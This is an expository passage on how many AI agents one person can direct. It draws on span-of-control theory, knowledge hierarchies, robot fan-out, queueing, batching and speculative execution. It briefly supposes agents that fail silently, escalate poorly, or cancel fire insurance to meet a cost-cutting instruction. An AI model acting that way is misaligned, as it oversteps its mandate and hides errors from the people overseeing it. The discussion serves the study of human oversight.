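Economists later built limited attention into their models under the name "rational inattention", which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023), in *Rational Inattention*, describe its starting point: people cannot process all the information available to them, but they can choose what to attend to. In the standard version, which *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) sets out, a person chooses how much to learn so as to maximise

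expected payoff − λ × information

where λ (lambda) is the cost of one unit of information. The amount of information is the mutual information between the facts and the person's choice, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is zero if the person would choose the same thing whatever the facts were, and it grows as the choice follows the facts more closely.

Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject reports, half of which are bad, and gains 1 for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. If λ is 0.5, a reviewer using the best strategy is right 88% of the time. If λ is 2, perhaps because the reports are harder to read, that falls to 62%. A reviewer who makes mistakes may therefore be using attention sensibly.

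In the model, people may rule out some options before they look at any evidence. If only 5% of the reports are bad and λ is still 0.5, the reviewer does best by approving everything unread. That would change if approving a bad report did enough damage.

The theory makes Simon's idea precise, but it assumes that people choose optimally what to ignore, and Simon spent much of his career disputing that people optimise in this way. It is also hard to test. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) points out that researchers have to make hard-to-verify assumptions about how people can acquire information. The paper adds that analysts who treat information as given, when people in fact had to acquire it, can overestimate how much people benefit from it, a mistake similar to that of Simon's friends, who counted only the price of the newspaper.

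In the standard model people decide for themselves what to ignore, whereas the reader of a digest leaves much of that decision to someone else. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, comes closer to the reader's position by including the mix of options that people encounter. When options take effort to identify, choices shift towards the features most common in that mix. Engh shows that a designer can make people better off by moving the mix towards what they have tended to choose, without estimating how much they value each option. The writer of a digest could follow a similar rule by including more of the kinds of items the reader has opened before, though this would not help the reader discover new interests.

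## How organisations stretch one person's direction over many workers

Digests shorten the reading but leave every decision to the person at the top. Large firms and armies also delegate most decisions. A general sets a campaign's plan and leaves thousands of smaller choices to officers and soldiers, who ask for help when they need it. If AI agents could work this way, one person could direct far more of them than the ten in the running example.

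### Graicunas and the limit of five

Management writers call the number of workers one person directs the span of control, and early writers thought it should be small. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average human brain works best when handling three to six other brains. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to show why the span should be small, in a paper reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937).

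Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimate their job because they count only their subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with each in the presence of the other, and has to keep in mind what each thinks of the other, which brings the total to six. With n subordinates there are n single relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. Together they come to

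n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Graicunas calculated that a supervisor with four subordinates has 44 relationships to manage, rising to 100 with five, 222 with six and 24,708 with twelve. He concluded that nobody should supervise more than five people, and most probably only four.

The formula doesn't include how much time these relationships take. To turn the count into a limit, Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Those are the numbers for four subordinates, so he in effect assumed the limit of four.

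Graicunas also made an exception for routine work and for subordinates whose tasks don't affect one another. The commander of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. The exception matters a great deal for AI agents, because ten agents that repair unrelated faults give a person ten relationships to watch, while ten that keep changing the same program could give 5,210 by Graicunas's count.

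Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, compared rules of this kind to proverbs, because each has an equally plausible opposite. Administrators were supposed to keep both spans and the number of levels small, which is impossible in a large organisation. Simon wrote two imaginary but plausible recommendations for a small health department. In one, eleven employees report to an overloaded health officer, who should appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the other, those two posts already exist and cause delays and repeated reviews, so the department should abolish them. Supporters of small spans had suggested three, five and even eleven as the right number, and Simon complained that they never explained how they chose it.

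### Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model that can be used to calculate how many workers one manager can direct. In the model, workers handle common problems themselves and pass rare ones up to someone who knows more, which is called escalation. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described this arrangement in 1924, saying that routine details never reached him and that he worked on the exceptions.

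Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, set out a simple version with two levels. Each worker takes on a problem without knowing how hard it is. A worker with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of all problems and takes the remaining 1 − z to an expert, whom the model calls a solver. Each request uses up a fixed amount of the solver's time, even if the solver turns out not to know the answer. The firm hires workers until their requests fill the solver's day. In everyday units,

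span = manager's minutes per day / (minutes per escalation × escalations per worker per day)

A manager who works 480 minutes a day can handle 32 escalations if each takes 15 minutes. If each worker escalates one problem every two days, the manager can direct 64 workers. The next table is based on a worker who meets ten problems a day, or a faster AI agent that meets a hundred.

| Problems per worker per day | Share settled without help | Escalations per worker per day | Span | Problems the whole team handles per day |
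|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 32 | 320 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 64 | 640 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 6.4 | 640 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 64 | 6,400 |

Making the workers ten times faster cuts the span from 64 to 6.4 and leaves the team's output at 640 problems a day. Output rises only when workers settle a larger share of problems themselves or when each escalation takes less time. The manager's limit of 32 escalations a day is like the limit of eight reviews a day in the running example, but the hierarchy gets more work done within its limit because most problems never reach the manager.

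A span of 64 also leaves the manager no spare time. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* models the supervisor as a service point where workers queue. As with requests for review, waits grow long well before the manager is fully occupied, so a practical span is smaller than 64. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs such delays against the cost of paying more managers and concludes that spans should generally widen towards the bottom. Hamilton had advised the same, recommending groups of three near the top of an army and six near the bottom.

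In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a model of this family to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, and estimated that hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30%. That is much less than a span of 64 might suggest, because managers add output only on problems that workers could not have solved alone, and give up their own production to do it.

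### What layers add and what they lose

Adding levels of management multiplies the number of workers one person's plan can reach. If one person directs 64 managers and each manager directs 64 workers, the plan reaches 4,096 workers. But the managers now interpret both the plan on its way down and news of problems on its way up.

The economist Oliver Williamson studied this loss in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and assumed that the losses compound. If 90% of an instruction survives the first step down and 95% of that survives the second, 85.5% reaches the worker.

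Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch of an owl, the result was recognisably a cat. People in these experiments were often satisfied they had left out only unimportant details.

Simon's dilemma can be put in numbers because losses compound at each step. The table compares several ways to reach 4,096 workers from one person and shows how much of the original intention survives if each step keeps 90% of it.

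| Span at every level | Steps from top to bottom | Intention that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 81% |
| 16 | 3 | 73% |
| 8 | 4 | 66% |
| 4 | 6 | 53% |

Wide spans look better here only because the table holds the loss per step constant. A manager with four subordinates has more time for each than a manager with 64, and should lose less. With a span of four, each step would have to preserve about 96.5% of the intention to match the 81% that survives with a span of 64. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also conclude that either wide or narrow spans can do better, depending on how much distortion a wider span adds compared with an extra level.

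Williamson used control loss to explain why firms stop growing. With a span of ten and 90% control, a new level multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work by only nine, while the firm pays all the workers and a growing number of managers. At some size, the extra work no longer covers the wages. Firms using cheap AI agents could grow much larger before reaching that point, but someone would still have to find the tenth of the work that misses the director's intention.

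Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, objected that the limit on a firm's size depends on how managers supervise. The height of the hierarchy sets no limit if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, but it may if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that this conclusion holds only with bold extra assumptions, and cited a mathematical refutation from 1981.

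The two sides partly describe different losses. Calvo and Wellisz were concerned with people not working when nobody is watching, and unpredictable checks give them a reason to work. Such checks do nothing for a worker who has sincerely misunderstood the instruction, and Williamson expected control loss even where everyone shared the same objectives. AI agents have one advantage over Bartlett's volunteers, because a firm can send the director's exact words to every agent at every level. But the agents still have to interpret those words, and the reports sent back up are summaries of summaries.

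### AI agents in the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's model. In their version, firms can turn computing power into any number of agents with identical knowledge, which can work on problems or advise people who are stuck. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource wherever people and agents work together.

In two of the paper's worked examples, each request for help takes half of an expert's working time, so the expert can answer only two per period, however much the agents know. If agents can solve 42.5% of problems alone, one expert can support about 3.5 of them. If they can solve 85%, the expert can support 13.3, because each agent asks for help less often.

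AI can also narrow a person's span, the number of workers they can support. Before AI arrives, the best experts advise the best human workers, who rarely need help. If agents have only an average worker's knowledge, the best experts switch to advising agents, which need help more often, so these experts' spans shrink. If agents have expert knowledge, every human who remains an adviser has a wider span. The agents also take over some of the advising, so the least expert human advisers go back to routine work.

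In this model, output can grow even when every expert is fully occupied. The agents that the experts have no time to support work alone and fail at problems that are too hard for them. Doubling the number of these agents doubles the number of easy problems they solve. Human time therefore limits progress on hard problems but not total output.

The model shows how a hierarchy can reduce the time people spend answering questions, but it only partly answers the case for a ceiling because it doesn't cover all of human direction. Ide and Talamàs say that it doesn't address where the work comes from, so nobody in it spends time setting goals. Nobody spends time reviewing either, because a worker who lacks the knowledge to solve a problem visibly produces nothing. The model therefore leaves open how much time people would need for goals and review.

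The paper also compares these autonomous agents with AI that may only advise. Output is higher with autonomous agents, and the most knowledgeable people earn more. The least knowledgeable do better when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their work. In this model, a rule that keeps people in charge of the work would reduce total output but help the least knowledgeable.

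### More people to give direction

A firm can also hire more directors. If one person can review eight cycles a day, ten people can review 80, as long as they don't spend much time agreeing with one another. Fred Brooks described this difficulty in software in 1975, when he observed that adding people to a late project makes it later, now known as Brooks's law. The number of pairs who may need to coordinate rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

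Liang extends the single-person model to a team of n people who each direct agents. The time to finish is

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

The first term, in which E is the size of the task and c is the human effort per unit of work, shrinks as more people share the job. The second term is the effort of keeping everyone's intentions consistent. The third is the effort of fitting their output together, and it grows with τ, the factor by which agents multiply each person's output. The best team size is the square root of cE/(β + γτ). The results for a task of 5,000 units are as follows.

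| Setting | Human effort per unit (c) | Output per person (τ) | Best team size | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic AI | 0.5 | 2 | 59.8 | 83.7 |
| Strong AI | 0.2 | 5 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| Frontier AI | 0.1 | 10 | 18.3 | 54.8 |

A tenfold cut in human effort per unit of work shortens the project by less than half. One person with frontier AI would need about 500 units of time, roughly nine times as long as the team of 18, so more directors still help. But a firm that gave frontier AI to its existing team of 100 would need 155 units, longer than it took without AI. Liang calls this slowdown the AI-era version of Brooks's law, and predicts smaller and more independent teams.

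Liang chose all the parameters instead of measuring them, and the result depends heavily on γ, the integration overhead, which Liang sets at zero for the team without AI and at 0.1 for the others. If γ were 0.1 for every team, the team without AI would take 110 units and frontier AI would halve the time. If γ were zero for every team, frontier AI would cut the time from 100 units to 32. The direction of the result is plausible, since Chen and Stratton's data on code reviews suggest that extra output creates extra work for colleagues, but the figure of 54.8 has no empirical basis.

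The model also assumes that everybody coordinates with everybody else, which hierarchies exist to prevent. A hundred people in a hierarchy need only 99 reporting lines. But Simon's objection then applies again, because two people with a shared problem must send it up to a common superior and wait for an answer. Extra directors also cannot shorten a chain of cycles in which each goal depends on the previous result.

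### Do agents know when to ask?

Human hierarchies rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. An employee told to cut costs knows not to cancel the fire insurance, and one who is unsure will usually ask. Garicano's model assumes that workers always know when they have failed. An AI agent that fails without noticing violates this assumption and makes the manager's span of control look larger than it is.

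The manager with 64 workers receives 32 escalations a day, because each worker meets ten problems a day and fails to solve one every two days. If agents replace the workers and notice only half of their failures, each agent escalates half as often and the manager appears able to direct 128 of them. Those agents then make 32 errors a day that nobody notices. If the agents instead noticed every failure but also escalated a tenth of the problems they had solved correctly, the manager could direct only 22.

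*Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the agent's choice as a trade-off between the harm from a wrong decision and a person's time. If an escalation takes 15 minutes and an error wastes five hours, an agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. To follow that rule, it needs calibrated confidence, so that when it is 95% sure, it is right 95% of the time. The study found that overconfident models went ahead when they should have deferred, underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled, and models differed substantially. A manager therefore can't assume that a span that works with one model will be safe with another.

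Researchers have begun to measure this ability directly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with known obstacles and a tool for questioning a simulated colleague, which is itself a language model. The colleague answers questions about real obstacles and replies that any others are irrelevant. The score combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of obstacles that the questions resolved. An agent that asks six questions, three of them relevant, and resolves three of four obstacles gets 50% and 75%, for a combined score of 60%. The score penalises both irrelevant questions and unresolved obstacles, but it can't reflect how much worse a silent error may be than an unnecessary question.

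Records of ordinary use are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session with its coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took as long as before, one person could follow about 1.6 times as many sessions. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by ai-agent-economy, highlights the study's finding that the agent stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Neither the intervention count nor the rate of clarification requests shows how often an agent should have asked and didn't.

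A firm could put a stronger model between the agents and the manager. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a junior model continually estimate its chance of success and defer to a stronger one when the expected benefit justifies it. If the stronger model settled four-fifths of what the agents escalated, the manager in the example could direct 320 agents instead of 64. The method worked in simulations, but it failed when the junior model's confidence was badly calibrated, and the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are good enough.

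Firms don't rely entirely on subordinates to know when to ask for help. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a "principle of exception" in accounting, under which a manager steps in when figures are out of line, whether or not anyone below has asked. A firm can set similar triggers for agents, such as a spending limit or a failed test. These triggers don't depend on an agent's confidence, but someone has to think of them in advance, and Garicano's model assumes that experts cannot write down everything they know. For example, a spending limit would not stop an agent from cancelling the fire insurance, because cancelling it saves money.

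## Directing many agents at once through batching and asynchronous work

A good hierarchy cuts the number of questions that reach the person in charge, but an agent that does ask still has to wait for an answer. The person can direct other agents while the first one works, and an agent can sometimes carry on while the person thinks. Such work is asynchronous, meaning neither side has to stop for the other. Robotics researchers studied it long before coding agents existed, because they wanted one operator to control several robots or drones.

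### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

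If neglect time equals machine time, fan-out is the number of agents that one person can keep busy, which is ten in the running example. But neglect time ends when a robot stops making good progress, which may be long before it stops moving. If an agent needs an hour of direction and works for nine hours but goes wrong after three, its fan-out is 4.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people at a time competed for prizes, each with 18 robots. No one could use that many, so the average number of robots in motion measured fan-out.

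| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The researchers inferred the effort per command from their other measurements, and it was about the same for all three types of robot. People could run more of the cleverer robots because each one kept going for longer after a command.

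By contrast, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time. The throughput bound predicts this pattern for faster agents.

### Why operators fell short of the formula

Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time without operators, by placing robots at random in the maze and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. These times were much longer than the robots ran in practice. Video recordings showed that operators turned robots away from dead ends early, and gave them short trips because they did not trust the robots with long ones.

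*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The study found that the two usual formulas overestimated fan-out, and that the error grows the more people misjudge what the robots can do. A better agent may therefore not raise fan-out until its user learns to rely on it.

Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer when there are more robots.

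In a later experiment, most of the delay came from problems that operators had not noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because operators had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while operators worked on their problems, and 35 seconds while operators dealt with other drones. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting when plans changed rarely and 72% when they changed often.

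Cummings and Mitchell add these delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the running example, one extra hour of waiting per cycle cuts fan-out from 10 to 5.5. With the drone data, the predicted number of drones fell by 36% to 67%. It fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

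Another version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that an assistant designed for managing agents could distract people from the agents that need help.

Julien Danjou, a chief executive who runs five to twenty AI agents on a busy day, applies fan-out to them in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. He notes that a stalled agent waits, whereas a drone may fall out of the sky. Delays are therefore less dangerous with most agents, though an agent heading the wrong way can still waste hours before anyone checks on it.

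### How long an answer takes

Even a person who notices every request at once cannot answer them all at once. If u is the share of the person's time that requests already take up, and an average answer takes h hours, the average time from a request to a complete answer is roughly

h / (1 − u)

For one-hour reviews, this comes to 2 hours when the person is busy 50% of the time, 5 hours at 80% and 20 hours at 95%. Filling the last few percentage points of a reviewer's time therefore adds a lot of delay.

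The formula assumes that one person answers requests in the order they arrive, that requests come at random and at an average rate that doesn't depend on the queue's length, and that some reviews take much longer than others. The earlier waiting times were lower because they excluded the time spent on the review itself and were calculated as if every review took exactly an hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that shows how much this variation matters. The average wait before a review begins is

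u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × h

where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. It is 0 when all reviews take equally long and 1 under the assumptions behind h/(1 − u).

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a person does tasks by hand in exactly 60 minutes each and is busy 80% of the time, so a new task waits two hours on average. With AI drafts, the person needs only 20 minutes to review each task, but one draft in twenty contains a mistake that later takes ten hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 50 minutes, yet the average wait rises to about six and a half hours because other tasks queue behind the long repairs.

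The assumption of a steady stream of requests fits a help desk better than a fixed team of agents. An agent that is waiting for an answer usually sends no new requests, so requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. The next table accounts for this in the running example, with nine hours of machine work per cycle and reviews that average an hour but vary widely.

| Agents | Share of the person's time taken | Request to complete answer | Whole cycle | Cycles per 8-hour day |
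|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 hours | 10.0 hours | 0.8 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.5 hours | 10.5 hours | 3.8 |
| 8 | 71% | 2.3 hours | 11.3 hours | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 3.0 hours | 12.0 hours | 6.7 |
| 15 | 98% | 6.3 hours | 15.3 hours | 7.8 |
| 20 | over 99% | 11.0 hours | 20.0 hours | 8.0 |

With ten agents, an answer takes three hours, about half of what h/(1 − u) gives. The person completes more than eight times as much work as with one agent, and each project runs only a fifth slower, so ten agents are a very good choice for anyone with ten separate projects. Going from ten agents to twenty is a poor choice, because it adds only 1.3 cycles a day and makes every cycle eight hours longer.

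Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that evidence, the person in the running example should direct no more than about eight agents.

### Switching and batching

The table leaves out the time people need to get back into a project after working on something else. Danjou cites Sophie Leroy's research on "attention residue", the part of a person's attention that stays on the previous task, and Gloria Mark's finding that people take more than 20 minutes to return fully to interrupted work. Mark's figure includes time spent on other work, though, since people usually worked on two other tasks before they came back. Danjou also cites Harold Pashler's experiments, in which the brain delayed choosing a response to one task until it had chosen a response to another, but admits that it is a stretch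 to apply results about split-second reactions to managing agents.

The time an operator needs to recall the situation after switching tasks is hard to measure, even in a laboratory. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks when an operator turned to a drone, but not when the operator had finished remembering the situation and begun to solve the problem.

Suppose it takes 10 minutes to switch to reviewing and 5 minutes to review one result. A person who reviews each result as it arrives spends 15 minutes on it. If the person lets ten results collect and reviews them in one sitting, the sitting lasts 60 minutes, or 6 minutes per result. For a batch of b results, the time per result is

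5 + 10/b minutes

Each result still takes at least 5 minutes however large the batch, so the gain from batching can't exceed 3 times. If switching took only 2 minutes, the limit would be 1.4 times. Osmani and Danjou both recommend batching from experience, and Danjou says it helps more than any tool, but neither measured how much time it saves.

The figure of 6 minutes per result holds only if one switch covers the whole batch. If leaving one's own work takes 6 of the 10 minutes per switch and recalling a particular project takes the other 4, ten results from ten projects take 9.6 minutes each. Batches work best when the results are alike, such as ten repairs to the same program.

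Batching can shorten the queue. If a result arrives every 12 minutes and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, they fall further and further behind. If reviewing results in pairs takes only 10 minutes per result, they can keep up. Batches of ten take even less of the person's time, but the first result in each batch waits 108 minutes for the other nine to arrive before the review starts.

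An error in that first result also stays undiscovered for 108 minutes. If it comes from a misunderstanding the agents share, the other nine results may contain it and need correction too. With batches of two, the reviewer would see the error before the agents had repeated it so often. The best batch size is therefore often the smallest that lets the reviewer keep up comfortably.

### Working ahead of approval

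An agent that has asked for approval can guess the answer and continue while it waits. Processors similarly start the instructions they expect to need next and discard the results if the guess was wrong. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to AI agents. A small, fast model predicted the agent's next action and started it while the larger model was still running. The predictions were right up to 55% of the time, and the method reduced delays by up to 20%.

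A person's approval can be much easier to predict than what a model will do. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action. But according to Hyrax, the company's data also show that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so a guess of "yes" to a plan would be right only 61% of the time.

Whether to work ahead depends on what a right guess saves and what a wrong one costs. If a right guess saves G, a wrong one costs L and the chance of being right is p, working ahead pays when

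p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a person will answer an agent's question in two hours, and the agent can guess the answer and keep working in the meantime. Each hour of delay costs $20, and each hour of the agent's work costs $5. A right guess saves $40, while a wrong one wastes $10 of computing and takes the person 15 minutes to undo, which costs another $25. Guessing therefore saves money on average if it has more than a 47% chance of being right. If the person didn't have to undo anything, 20% would be enough, so the person's time is likely to be the main expense of a bad guess.

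On these figures, an agent should start on a plan before the person approves it, but should not go on to a second plan that builds on the first. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the person will approve both is only 37%.

The calculation changes if a wrong guess does lasting damage. A guess that could destroy data worth $10,000 would have to be right more than 99.6% of the time, so even a 97% approval rate would be too low. For this reason, *Speculate with Memory* (2026) lets its system work ahead only on actions that read information, such as searching a database. The system in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) prepares unsafe steps but holds them until the user's instructions are final, and cancels earlier steps if the user says something that makes them wrong.

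*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found that 36% of published instructions for coding agents required human approval, mostly for steps that were destructive or involved money, outside parties or software already in use.

A wrong guess also wastes less if the agent can keep the parts it got right. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research system that accepts new instructions while it works, discards whatever depended on the old ones and keeps the rest. If someone asks for a report on three countries and later drops one, the system could keep its research on the other two.

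### People who run several agents

Studies of people who already work this way suggest that one person can, in practice, direct well under ten agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. Most started extra sessions to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting, and eight usually ran three. Participants often discovered that an agent had been waiting on a question nobody had seen. One found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

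Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which tasks might conflict and which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers each completed short sets of coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they finished 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3. This fits the drone study, in which failing to notice problems caused most of the waiting.

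However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people could keep up the pace for a day.

The benefit is hard to measure over longer periods because people do other things while their agents run. METR (2026) found that some developers in a trial could not easily say how long a task had taken for this reason. In February 2026, METR also published an analysis that did not rely on people timing themselves. It covered 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January.

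A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The analysis compared this estimate with the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person typed to several agents during it.

The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the largest saving, 11.6 times on the central estimate, averaged 2.3 main agents running whenever any were active. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents and had savings of 2.1 to 6.3 times. The first person often had more than ten sessions open, so most must have been idle at any given moment.

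Running more agents at once can explain only part of the difference in savings. The top user ran 2.2 times as many agents as the person with the smallest saving, but saved 5.5 times as much. That user also used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day and wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more.

METR treats the savings as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip, and in a sample of eight code changes from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The language model tended to overestimate how long tasks would take without AI. METR had only 34 human estimates to check against, and the model's estimates typically differed from them by a factor of two or three. If someone spent half an hour reading results without typing,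 that time would have been counted as zero. With seven people and no random assignment, the data cannot show that running more agents caused the savings.

A survey of a broader group of workers points to a similar number of agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group asked 1,488 full-time US workers about their use of AI. Those who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity fell sharply among those who used four or more. Workers who had to oversee AI closely also reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder. These results are self-reported, and an AI tool is not the same as an agent.

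Engineers at OpenAI likewise found three to five sessions comfortable, and Danjou manages about six on a good day. If three agents take up all of a developer's time, human direction accounts for about a third of each agent's cycle, compared with a tenth in the running example. But some of these people may stop at three because they can't keep track of more, or because they have their own work to do.

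### The time that remains

Suppose a project has three work cycles, each depending on the one before, and the machines' time is negligible. The person takes four hours to get to each result and one hour to deal with it, so the project takes 15 hours. If a better dashboard halves the four-hour delay, the project takes nine hours.

The agent can save even more time by working ahead. If it correctly guesses the first two decisions, the person can review all three cycles in one sitting, and the project takes seven hours. If the person were always on call, the project could be finished in three hours without any guessing. None of these methods can bring the project below three hours, because the person has to make three decisions that take an hour each.

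Total output has a similar limit. In the batching example, a person completes 32 reviews in an eight-hour day when handling them one at a time, 80 in batches of ten, and 96 with no switching at all. To increase output further, the person would have to spend less than five minutes on each decision or make each decision cover more work.

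## Longer delegated tasks and the work done per human decision

A developer who spends five minutes on each decision can make at most 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. If each decision starts ten minutes of agent work, the agents do 16 hours of work a day, and if each starts ten hours, they do 960 hours. People who expect longer tasks to raise this limit think tasks can keep getting longer without each decision taking more time.

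### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

Amdahl's law takes the size of the job as fixed. In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger job. A weather service that needs its forecast by six o'clock will use the extra power to work on a finer grid rather than to finish earlier.

Gustafson therefore held the time fixed and let the job grow. If people take a share s of the fixed period and the machines become k times faster, the amount of work done in that period rises by a factor of

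s + (1 − s)k

The table applies both laws to the running example, with one human hour and nine machine hours.

| Machine speed-up (k) | Amdahl: speed-up of the same job | Gustafson: growth of the work done in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 900.1 |

The two laws are consistent. The job enlarged for machines ten times faster would have taken 91 hours at the starting speed, and one human hour is only 1.1% of that. Amdahl's formula also gives a gain of 9.1 when the human share is 1.1%. Gustafson's gain is larger only if the larger job still takes the person just one hour. If the human part grew with the job, as Liang's model assumes, the gain would fall back to 5.3.

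A chain of dependent decisions also finishes no sooner, because each cycle still takes ten hours. Liang accepts that people can get through more routine problems in the same time, as Gustafson's law describes, but doesn't think this speeds up exploration.

### How long a task agents can finish

Handing over larger jobs only helps if agents can finish them. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human hours, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how it measures this. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

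p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, and it can be much shorter than H. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On the same curve, its chance of success would reach 99% only for tasks of about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

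A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as a single long task.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an hour, according to a February 2026 estimate made before a correction to METR's calculations.

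The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. Few were long enough to make it fail, and for the longest ones METR often had to guess how much time a person would need. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The length of the time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon between 5 and 28 hours.

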